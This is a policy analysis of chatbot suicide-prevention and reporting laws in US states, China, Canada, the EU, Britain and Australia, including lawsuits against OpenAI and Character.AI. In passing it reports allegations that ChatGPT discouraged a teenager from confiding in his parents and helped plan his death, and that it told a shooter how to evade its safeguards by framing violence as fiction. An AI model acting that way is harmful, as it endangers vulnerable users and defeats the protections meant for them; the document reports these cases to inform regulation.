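The company could not rely on its own chat logs, because a user who has fallen silent looks the same in them as one who has recovered. Independent researchers would need to ask participants every few weeks, outside the chatbot, whether they had had suicidal thoughts and whom they had told. Those answers would have to be anonymous too. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide prevention study in the American military, notes that people understate suicidal thoughts when researchers can identify them. Participants in that study built a code from their answers to personal questions, a method that has linked up to 92.7% of responses over time without names.

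If half of suicidal participants normally told the chatbot, the study would need about 1,600 of them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 45%. Measuring *b* and *r* takes many more people. Detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 5% to 4% a year would take about 6,700 suicidal participants per group, and detecting a fall in deaths from 0.2% to 0.16% would take about 176,000. A single company could measure the changes in disclosure and attempts, but measuring the change in deaths would probably require several companies to pool their results over years.

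Volunteers for such a study may trust the company more than other users do, so the experiment would probably underestimate how many people stop confiding. Researchers could check this by running an anonymous survey in a state that is about to introduce a reporting law and in neighbouring states that are not, then repeating it after the law takes effect. They would need the first survey because they could not reconstruct later what people used to tell their chatbots.

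## Laws for chatbots in the United States

Recent laws in California, New York, Washington and Oregon require chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but not to tell the police or an ambulance service. From July 2027, California will also require companies to act when a child seems to be in imminent danger, either by alerting a parent or by offering the child a direct line to a counsellor.

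### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm to a crisis service, such as a telephone helpline. Operators must also publish the protocol on their websites.

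The law has no separate rule for intent, plans or imminent danger, so the same duty applies whether a user writes that life feels pointless or that they have chosen a date to kill themselves. Once the operator has shown that user the referral, the referral rule requires nothing more.

Starting in July 2027, operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Operators must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. This differs from mandated reporting because the law forbids including "any identifiers or personal information about users", so officials cannot learn from the reports who received a referral.

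The statistics in the reports will be hard to interpret. They count referrals instead of people, so one user who sees the notice thirty times adds as much to the total as thirty users who each see it once. A low total could mean that few users are suicidal or that the software misses most of those who are. Hanson expects operators to struggle to report accurately while their models miss indirect signs. The state would learn much more from the number of users involved and a clinician's review of a random sample.

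Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family could not sue a company under this law for failing to alert anyone, because the law does not require an alert.

### "Evidence-based methods"

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This requirement appears in the section on annual reports, so a company could argue that it governs only how cases are counted. That argument would be weaker under Oregon's law, which makes evidence-based detection part of the protocol itself. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, Connecticut requires evidence-based methods to detect suicidal users and "clinical best practices and expertise" to respond to them. New York requires "reasonable efforts", and Washington "reasonable methods".

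California's and Oregon's laws don't define "evidence-based". The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or what a protocol needs besides a crisis referral to be reasonable.

A lenient court might accept published tests showing that the software recognises explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, as most current models do. A stricter court might want evidence that the software identifies people who go on to attempt suicide, which no chatbot company could supply. The lenient reading fits the statutes better because they concern what users express, not what they later do. Even under that reading, a company should have to do more than name a respected clinical questionnaire. Questionnaires are tested on people who answer their questions, so software that applies one to a chat log without asking the user its questions needs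 separate testing.

Privacy law makes it harder to collect the data needed to train an accurate detector of suicidal intent. Hanson explains that developers would need large numbers of real clinical conversations. One standard way to anonymise health records under HIPAA removes 18 kinds of identifier, which can also remove context the software needs, but keeping that context makes it easier for a powerful model to identify patients. Hanson also cites Vermont's H 814, which requires consent that people can later withdraw. If the people most worried about privacy are also those most likely to hide suicidal thoughts, a detector trained only on willing patients will have the least data on the users who are most important to identify.

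### How the states differ

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by June 2026, all of which required crisis referrals. The table compares five of them. New York's law has applied since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and California's since January 2026. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut's rules for companion chatbots take effect the same month, according to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*. The table's New York entries come from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), the Oregon entries from Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), and most of the Connecticut entries from a summary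 by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

| | Who is covered | Trigger | Required act | Third-party notice | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | User expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Crisis referral, plus yearly statistics for the state | None | Lawsuits by injured people |
| New York, article 47 | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect, and a crisis referral | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
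| Washington, HB 2225 | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Crisis referral, plus a published yearly count | None | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | Referral to 988, further intervention if the user persists, and a published yearly count | None | Private lawsuits for actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
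| Connecticut, SB 5 | AI companions, with exclusions for business and some narrow tools | Risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | Referral to mental health evaluation and treatment | None in DLA Piper's summary | Probably the attorney general |

Many people confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it matters whether each law covers them. California's law very probably covers ChatGPT, because it applies to any chatbot "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and exempts business and productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. New York's law covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that New York's law doesn't cover ChatGPT,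 although ChatGPT behaves much like the systems the law describes when it has agreed to be someone's therapist.

Sophie Rottenberg lived in New York and died about nine months before the state's law took effect. If the law had applied to ChatGPT at the time, its referral rule would have added little, because ChatGPT had already recommended a therapist and the 988 line.

Oregon's law comes closest to dealing with an adult who ignores a referral. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts or intent, the operator's protocol must draw on clinical expertise to set out how the chatbot "provides additional intervention". A chatbot that mentions 988 once and then drops the subject might not comply. But the chatbot itself has to intervene, which suggests asking about safety or offering a counsellor again, and the provision does not require contacting anyone else. Washington allows "automated or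 human-mediated responses", which would let an operator's own staff make the referral.

### Adam's Law and the alert to parents

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, which lawmakers named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

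- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable and tell the child about it. The operator must not do this if the notice risks serious harm to the child.
- Give the child an easy way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline.

An operator that builds a button for calling 988 can therefore comply without notifying any parent.

The June draft of the bill had no such choice. According to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), it required default notices to linked parents within 12 hours when an account showed a substantial risk of harm. "Harm" included financial loss and intrusions on privacy, so parents might have received notices about matters far less urgent than suicide. The final law has a narrower trigger, and its exception for dangerous homes would protect a teenager whose father might react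 violently. Lawmakers could have kept both improvements and still required a notice whenever home was safe.

The helpline option is more useful for children whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, because the operator has no parent account to notify. It is a limited form of warm handoff, and the child has to start it.

Both options require the operator to first determine that the threat is credible and imminent. The law doesn't specify who should make that judgement or how quickly. A company with few reviewers might rarely make that judgement, though it would still have to give a child a crisis referral.

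The duty to tell a parent is stricter after a child has been hurt. If an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable, even if the parent's and child's accounts are not linked. There is no exception for a dangerous home. The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. It seems odd to require notice when it may be too late, but let the operator decide whether to warn a parent while the child can still be protected.

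Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol. They cannot sue over the notice required after serious self-harm, so only prosecutors can enforce that requirement.

Adam's Law could also protect some adults, because an operator may give everyone the protections meant for children instead of determining users' ages. An adult in imminent danger would then also get the direct connection to 988.

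SB 1119 removes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, and does not delay the removal. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but the new crisis and time-limit rules begin in July 2027, so there may be six months when neither set applies. The crisis referral for users of all ages stays in force.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, but halted it after child-safety groups criticised it for bypassing the legislature. Industry groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft of SB 1119 unless lawmakers amended it. The final version passed by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for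 Children*, and OpenAI supported it. Because the bill passed so easily, other states may copy it, including its choice between the parent and the helpline.

### Other bills and new laws

New York enacted a second chatbot law in October 2026. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) describes twelve categories of unsafe feature that companies may not offer to minors from January 2027. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, wrote that it would stop chatbots from encouraging children to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Neither account mentions a duty to contact those adults. The law may still make parents more likely to learn of a teenager's distress, because a chatbot that tells her to hide it would violate the law.

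The April version of a California bill, AB 1988, would require a chatbot to pause the conversation after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to 988, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill, and the board's staff recommended supporting it. A pause could interrupt a conversation that is making someone worse, but it could also leave a person alone at a bad moment. People who know about the rule might also avoid disclosing a second time.

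In chatbot bills, provisions on responding to harm can include "emergency reporting to law enforcement", according to a survey by Gluck and Fryc. A bill about violence against others could use the same words, so this is weak evidence of support for reporting people who endanger only themselves. In June 2026, MultiState described comprehensive AI legislation in Congress as stalled.

### Whom a company may tell

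The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts when certain online services may disclose the contents of their users' communications. An emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), allows a provider to give contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. "Any person" includes the user. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, much like the HIPAA rule for clinicians. Because the emergency must require disclosure without delay, the exception applies much more clearly to a user who plans suicide tonight than to one who plans it next month.

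The exception covers disclosures to government bodies, such as a police force, but not to a parent, a friend or a privately run crisis centre. Even a short alert that a user has discussed suicide might count as a disclosure, because the Act's definition of contents includes the substance or meaning of a message. To alert someone outside government, a company would therefore normally rely on the user's consent, which OpenAI's Trusted Contact obtains in advance. Federal law may thus make it easier for a company to call the police about a suicidal adult than to call his sister, although many people in this debate would prefer that it call the sister.

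It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store and process their data. A chatbot company stores and processes what users write, but users are writing to the company's own software. That makes the company more like the recipient of a letter, who may show it to anyone. The protection for stored data also depends partly on whether the provider may use the data for other purposes, such as training its models. A cautious company would assume that the Act applies, get users' consent for alerts to private individuals, and use the emergency exception only for reports to the police.

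Adam's Law addresses such conflicts by not requiring any action that would violate federal law. This exception could matter most when a parent's account is not linked, because the child may never have agreed to the notices sent to that parent.

State health-data laws add another limit. Hanson notes that Connecticut's privacy law, like Washington's, tightly restricts the use of inferences about someone's mental health. From January 2027, both states will also require companies to detect suicidal users. A company can cite that duty to justify the detection, but it would have a harder time justifying an alert to a relative, which neither state's detection rule requires. A state that wanted such alerts would do better to authorise them expressly in its health-data law than to leave companies unsure which statute prevails.

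### If the state orders the search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that scans conversations for its own reasons, but a company that scans because the state requires it may count as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The court upheld the tests as reasonable, mainly because of the danger to public safety.

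Current state laws already require companies to detect suicidal intent, but the user then gets a helpline number and no official sees the result. A law that required companies to search every conversation and send some to the police would be much more open to legal challenge. The state could reply, as in *Skinner*, that its aim was to prevent deaths, not to gather evidence of crimes. That reply would be stronger if the law barred police from using the conversations in a prosecution.

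A suicide reporting law could also follow the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires companies to report material they know about but not to look for it. The duty would then apply only to cases a company already knew about, which is roughly what Anat Lior proposes for violence. This would help less in states such as Oregon, where a separate law already requires companies to look for such cases.

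A report would not automatically entitle officers to enter the user's home. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), police had entered the home of a man they feared was suicidal and taken his guns. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the police's general caretaking role did not justify entering without a warrant. Officers can still enter without one if they reasonably believe that someone inside needs emergency help. A message sent ten minutes ago about an attempt in progress would probably support that belief, but a reviewer's impression of a week of gloomy conversations might not.

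### Failure to alert in the courts

Several families have asked courts to order alerts that state laws do not require. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that ChatGPT had discouraged him from going to his parents. They sought damages and orders requiring age checks, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and notices to parents when minors express suicidal ideation. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

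Both sides' figures could be accurate. If so, OpenAI had repeatedly made the kind of referral SB 243 now requires, and his parents still did not know. The family also alleges that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death. SB 243 would now separately require a protocol to prevent such replies, whether or not the company alerted anyone.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. One, from the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who had died by suicide, asked the court to make OpenAI alert users' emergency contacts when users express suicidal ideation. This would be much broader than a rule for imminent danger, since it would cover adults with passing thoughts of suicide. In a related complaint against Google, the father of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that repeated flags on his son's account led to no restriction. Each family will have a stronger argument if it can show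 that an employee knew of the danger, and not only that software detected it.

The families may not have to establish a general duty to report, because they can argue that a chatbot is a defective product if it lacks a feasible safety feature, and that an alert is such a feature. OpenAI's alerts for parents and trusted contacts help show that alerts are feasible. Many courts would not let a jury treat improvements made after a death as proof of fault, but would allow them as evidence of feasibility if the company disputed it. A family would also have to persuade the jury that an alert would probably have changed what happened, which is hard to show in any single case.

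Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, in an early test of the product theory. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, the two companies settled several suits over harm to minors in early 2026. Garcia's was among them, so her case left no ruling on whether the companies should have alerted anyone.

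Complying with the new statutes will not protect companies from such suits, because the California and Oregon chatbot laws both leave an operator's other legal duties intact. A company could prove that it made every referral SB 243 requires and still face a jury over its decision not to report the user to anyone.

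## Laws for chatbots in Canada, China, Europe and elsewhere

China has gone further than any American state. Since 15 July 2026, it has required companies that offer AI companions there to contact a relative or another named person when a user of any age is clearly in life-threatening danger, including from suicide. The companies do not have to tell the police. Canada's parliament is considering a bill that would make chatbots interrupt a suicidal user and point them to a human counsellor. The European Union, Britain and Australia regulate some of what chatbots do, but none has a rule designed to make a company tell someone that a user is suicidal.

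### China's draft and its final rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for public comment on services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). A provider that noticed a serious risk to a user's life would have had to send a prepared message that calmed the user, encouraged them to seek help and offered professional assistance. If the user explicitly said they were going to attempt suicide or harm themselves, the provider would have had to have a human take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

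Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’* described this as a duty towards minors and older people. The draft's wording covered everyone, but only minors and older users had to name a contact when they registered, so the provider might have had nobody to call for most other adults.

The final rules, which the regulator and four other government bodies issued in April 2026, close that gap. A Japanese law firm has translated them in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under Article 12, providers must require users to register and supply necessary information, including their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 sets out what the provider must do when something goes wrong:

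- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate replies that calm the user and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user is clearly in an extreme situation that threatens their life or health, such as carrying out suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in with suitable help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The same applies if the user is suffering, or has already suffered, a major financial loss.

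Anat Lior suggested that even adult users might have to name an emergency contact. China generally requires this for companion services and has extended the rule to people who have lost their savings to fraud.

It is unclear how close the danger has to be. City-Yuwa's wording suggests that the act must be under way or about to happen. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the trigger as "self-harm/suicide intent", which could include a plan for next month. If a provider received a message like Sophie Rottenberg's, about a plan several weeks away, it could defend either calling her mother or waiting.

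The Chinese rule resembles OpenAI's Trusted Contact but lacks several of its protections. Article 13 requires providers to respect users' privacy, but it doesn't require them to warn the user before they contact anyone or limit what they may tell the contact. It makes no exception for a teenager whose guardian is violent. The rules also don't require providers to check that the contact has agreed to the role, so a user who wants to be left alone can enter the number of someone who will never answer.

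The draft also came close to mandating reporting. Article 23 required a provider that found a "major safety hazard" in a user to restrict or end that user's access, keep the records and report to the relevant authorities. The phrase could have covered a suicidal user, but it could also have meant someone who was misusing the service. The corresponding article in the final rules concerns hazards in the service itself and no longer mentions reporting.

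The fines are small. A company that breaks the rules and endangers someone's life or health, with harmful consequences, can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. MiniMax, a Chinese company, earned more than $18.7 million in the first nine months of 2025 from its companion app Xingye and the overseas version, Talkie, according to Sixth Tone. At that rate, the maximum fine is less than half a day's revenue from the apps. Regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, a much stronger threat.

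### Why a human takeover is hard

The most unusual part of the draft was the requirement for a human to take over the conversation. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) called it "striking and logistically complicated". It also reported an objection from Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law, that the crisis could get worse if another person suddenly appears in a sensitive conversation that the user thought was private.

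Daum's objection is strongest when the takeover comes without warning. Someone who has told only a chatbot about a suicide plan discovers, during a crisis, that a stranger has been reading. A warm handoff avoids most of this problem, because the chatbot asks first and the user can say no. Daum's objection also applies to the part of the rule that was kept, because a user who gets a call from an alarmed father learns just as plainly that the conversation was not private.

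The final rules leave out the human takeover. This spares providers the cost of keeping trained staff ready around the clock, but it removes the only step that guaranteed a human would read the conversation before a relative heard about it. Providers must still employ enough staff to manage content, but Article 13 does not stop software from deciding to alert a relative and sending the message by itself. Human review can remove most false alarms, as the worked example of a detection system showed, so a Chinese provider that skips it could alarm many families for no reason.

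Zhao Wenya, a lawyer in Beijing, told Sixth Tone that the draft's "very strict" duties would require software better at recognising suicidal intent. That difficulty remains in the final version. Zhang Jiyu, a law professor quoted in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), is more hopeful. He thinks chatbots could give supportive replies when the risk is general and alert designated contacts when it is more serious, and that such systems will protect users better as more companies adopt them.

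That is a reasonable hope, but the rules will produce little public evidence for it. Providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must assess how well they identify and respond to crises, and send the assessment to a provincial regulator. They don't have to publish how many contacts they have alerted, how many alerts were mistaken or what happened to the users.

### How Chinese companies responded

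The largest companies mostly responded by withdrawing their companion features. Tencent removed the one in its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba removed theirs from Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, and that some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners.

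The duty to contact somebody is probably not the main reason for these closures. The rules also forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, or encouraging emotional dependence in anyone. Chinese regulators had already been pursuing companion apps over sexual content.

The closures limit whom the rule protects. The rule covers only "sustained" emotional interaction, a word missing from the draft's definition, and exempts services such as work assistants and question-answering tools if they don't involve such interaction. Doubao and Qwen still offer their general assistants. A student who uses one for homework and writes one night that she wants to die may fall outside the rule, although she may need help as much as someone with a virtual boyfriend.

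Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft Chinese technical standards, has proposed a test based on how the software behaves instead of how the company markets it. According to Singer and Sheehan, a conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the software actively recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. A general assistant that comforts a suicidal user could easily meet all three. But a company could also escape the duty by making its chatbot colder, which would be bad for the user.

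Some people moved to smaller apps, several of which then began to ask for identity documents. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its companion app. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rules took effect, still said only that the app "may" verify a user's age. Minors can also register with an adult's phone number or identity number, in which case the emergency contact may be whoever they chose to enter.

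### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's rules for calling the police

In Canada, the debate about reporting chatbot users began with violence against others. In February 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. Some employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided the conversations did not show credible and imminent planning. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, only after the attack.

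Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and later that month OpenAI told them it had relaxed its criteria for referring cases. A user no longer had to reveal a target, a means and a time before the company would refer a case. Specialists in mental health and behaviour would help with difficult cases, and the company would set up a direct contact with Canadian police. OpenAI said it would have referred the shooter's account under the new rules.

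That last statement is less informative than it sounds, because a company can always describe, in hindsight, a rule that would have caught the one case everybody now knows about. The drawback of a looser rule is that OpenAI would also have reported other people, and it did not say how many.

These changes concerned users who endanger other people, not adults who endanger only themselves. According to Just Security, OpenAI says its reviewers may notify a teenager's linked parents in cases of acute distress and, "in rare cases", law enforcement.

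The case does illustrate two problems that also affect suicide reports. First, banning someone does not make them safe, and it stops the company from seeing what they do next. Second, the outcome depends on the reporting threshold. OpenAI had the conversations and employees who were worried about them, but it did not report them because the case did not fit its definition of imminence. A law that required reports only of "imminent risk" would leave companies to make the same judgement about suicidal users, with penalties if they got it wrong.

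In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. British Columbia's attorney general then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026). The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applied to technology companies, and pointed to a bill before parliament.

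### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill mostly concerns social media but also creates duties for chatbots. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman quotes its definition, which covers publicly available chatbots that a person could use to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship or "therapeutic support". The definition depends on what people can do with a chatbot, not how the company markets it, so it very probably includes ChatGPT. Regulations would still have to specify which services the duties apply to.

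The crisis rule would apply when a user expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone else. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service. That service would have to suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

American state laws generally accept a helpline number. Canada's Bill C-34 adds that somebody must be there to answer, which would rule out a service that closes at night or offers only another chatbot. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) interprets this to mean that the crisis service must connect the user with a person. This may change little in practice, because Canada's 988 line answers calls and texts at all hours, and a chatbot operator could probably comply by interrupting the chat with that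 number. The user would still have to contact the line, and nobody else would learn of the danger.

The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes suicidal thoughts as an emergency in which the service must step in. Under the bill, someone who mentions a passing wish to be dead would get the same interruption as someone who has chosen a date. If the chatbot shows a crisis line number and keeps talking, the interruption does little harm. If it stops replying, it may leave the user alone just after they have disclosed something painful, which Saltz and Leibowicz warned could itself cause harm. The published descriptions of the clause don't make clear which of these "interrupt" requires. Parliament could settle this by stating that the conversation may continue.

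Under the bill, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content suggesting that a person will kill or seriously harm someone else. Companies would also have to file safety plans that publicly disclose any criteria they have for such referrals. The bill would not itself require companies to report users, even when the danger is to others. It has no comparable provisions for users who endanger only themselves, although Canada's privacy law already permits disclosure in an emergency.

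The penalties are far heavier than China's. The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose larger ones for the most serious offences. Companies could defend themselves by showing that they had taken proper care.

Sookman notes that the bill creates no general right to sue over online harms. Kristie Carrier, who is suing OpenAI after her daughter's death by suicide, would therefore have to rely on existing law even if the bill had already passed. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that the bill's new duties would still make cases against AI companies easier to argue.

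### The privacy objection to the Canadian bill

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, sets out the main objection in Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy … at risk*. He argues that a company can't interrupt every suicidal user without examining every conversation, and that vague duties and large fines will lead it to watch users more closely, keep more records and pass doubtful cases to the police. Users, he argues, will then avoid discussing mental illness, crime or extremism, even for innocent reasons.

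Neilson is right about the scanning, because a chatbot that has to react the moment someone mentions suicide must analyse each message for signs of it. Supporters can cite the government's assurance that the bill does not require services to monitor all harmful content proactively. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* likewise says that the bill does not make operators search for such content, but neither statement addresses Neilson's complaint. Scanning that only interrupts the chat does, however, intrude on users' privacy much less than a report would.

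He is less convincing when he suggests that the RCMP might count as a "crisis intervention service" and so receive suicidal users' conversations. As Sookman describes the clause, the operator must direct the user to the service but does not have to send the service anything. A user directed to the police could decline to call them.

Neilson's point about incentives deserves more weight. After Tumbler Ridge, no large company will want to admit in a published safety plan that it has no criteria for calling the police. Once a company has a team that refers threats to the RCMP, it could easily extend the practice to suicidal users, whose messages arrive in the same queue and sometimes mention other people. The bill could prevent this by specifying what companies may do with conversations that show a risk only to the user.

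The government accepts that the bill affects privacy. The justice minister's statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages. As in the United States, a court would presumably object more to a rule that sent conversations to the police than to one that showed the user a phone number.

By 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left, and it planned to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) points out that the government has a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can decide which changes succeed. Its account of the hearings is mostly about the proposed ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate. If the committee keeps focusing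 on those issues, the crisis rule may pass with its ambiguities unresolved.

Even then, DLA Piper expects it to take years for every provision to come into force, because regulations must supply so much of the detail. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who leads a Canadian AI safety group, says in rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026) that how well the bill works will depend heavily on those details.

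### The European Union

A European Union law requires some online companies to report threats to life, but it probably does not cover suicide. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A service that suspects a crime threatening a person's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

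This settles which police force a company should contact when it doesn't know where the user is. But the duty applies only when the company suspects a crime. European countries generally do not treat a suicide attempt as one, so a user's plan to end their own life would not normally trigger the article. It could apply if somebody else was pressuring the user into suicide, which is a crime in many member states, or if the user also planned to kill a partner or child.

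It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. ChatGPT stores what its users write, as a hosting service does, but it also generates the replies. Lawmakers wrote the article mainly with social networks and similar platforms in mind.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits what a company may do voluntarily. It allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's vital interests, which essentially means their life. But messages about suicidal thoughts are also health data, which a company may use on this ground only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent.

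A user who has lost consciousness during an attempt clearly meets that test, but an adult who calmly refuses help may not. A reviewer who has read only some of the person's messages would find it hard to judge whether distress has left that person unable to decide. Facebook kept its suicide-detection system out of the EU because of the rules on health data, and a chatbot company would have similar reasons for caution.

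A company could instead rely on explicit consent. An adult who names a trusted contact and understands what the contact will learn can agree to the alert in advance. China's version would be harder to justify in Europe, because consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a user who can't open an account without naming a contact has little freedom to refuse. A member state could also pass a law allowing alerts for reasons of substantial public interest, provided the law was proportionate and included safeguards.

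The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. These reports may help regulators find a dangerous product, but they are about the company and come after the harm, so they cannot bring help to the user.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users can encounter one another's content, search services and pornography sites. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, said that a chatbot falls under the act if, for example, it lets users share the characters they have made or searches several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person and does not search the web could fall outside the act, though many people disclose suicidal thoughts in that setting.

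In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in Britain, so the change would give companies a stronger reason to prevent their chatbots from doing either. It would not make companies tell anyone that a user was in danger. The act does provide for reports to the authorities about child sexual abuse material, which suggests that Parliament deliberately left out a similar duty for suicide.

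British data protection law is more permissive than the GDPR about voluntary alerts. It allows an organisation to use health data without consent to protect a child, or an adult with care needs who can't protect themselves, if asking for consent would be unreasonable or would put the person at greater risk. A company might be able to rely on this rule to alert someone about a suicidal 15-year-old. It is less clear that the rule covers an otherwise healthy 30-year-old, because suicidal thoughts alone may not count as a need for care and support.

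*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists Australia among the places with enforceable rules prompted by deaths and other tragedies involving companion chatbots. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registered industry codes in 2025, and their chatbot provisions took effect in March 2026. They require companies to keep children away from sexual material and from content that promotes suicide or self-harm, if necessary by checking users' ages. A company that ignores a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

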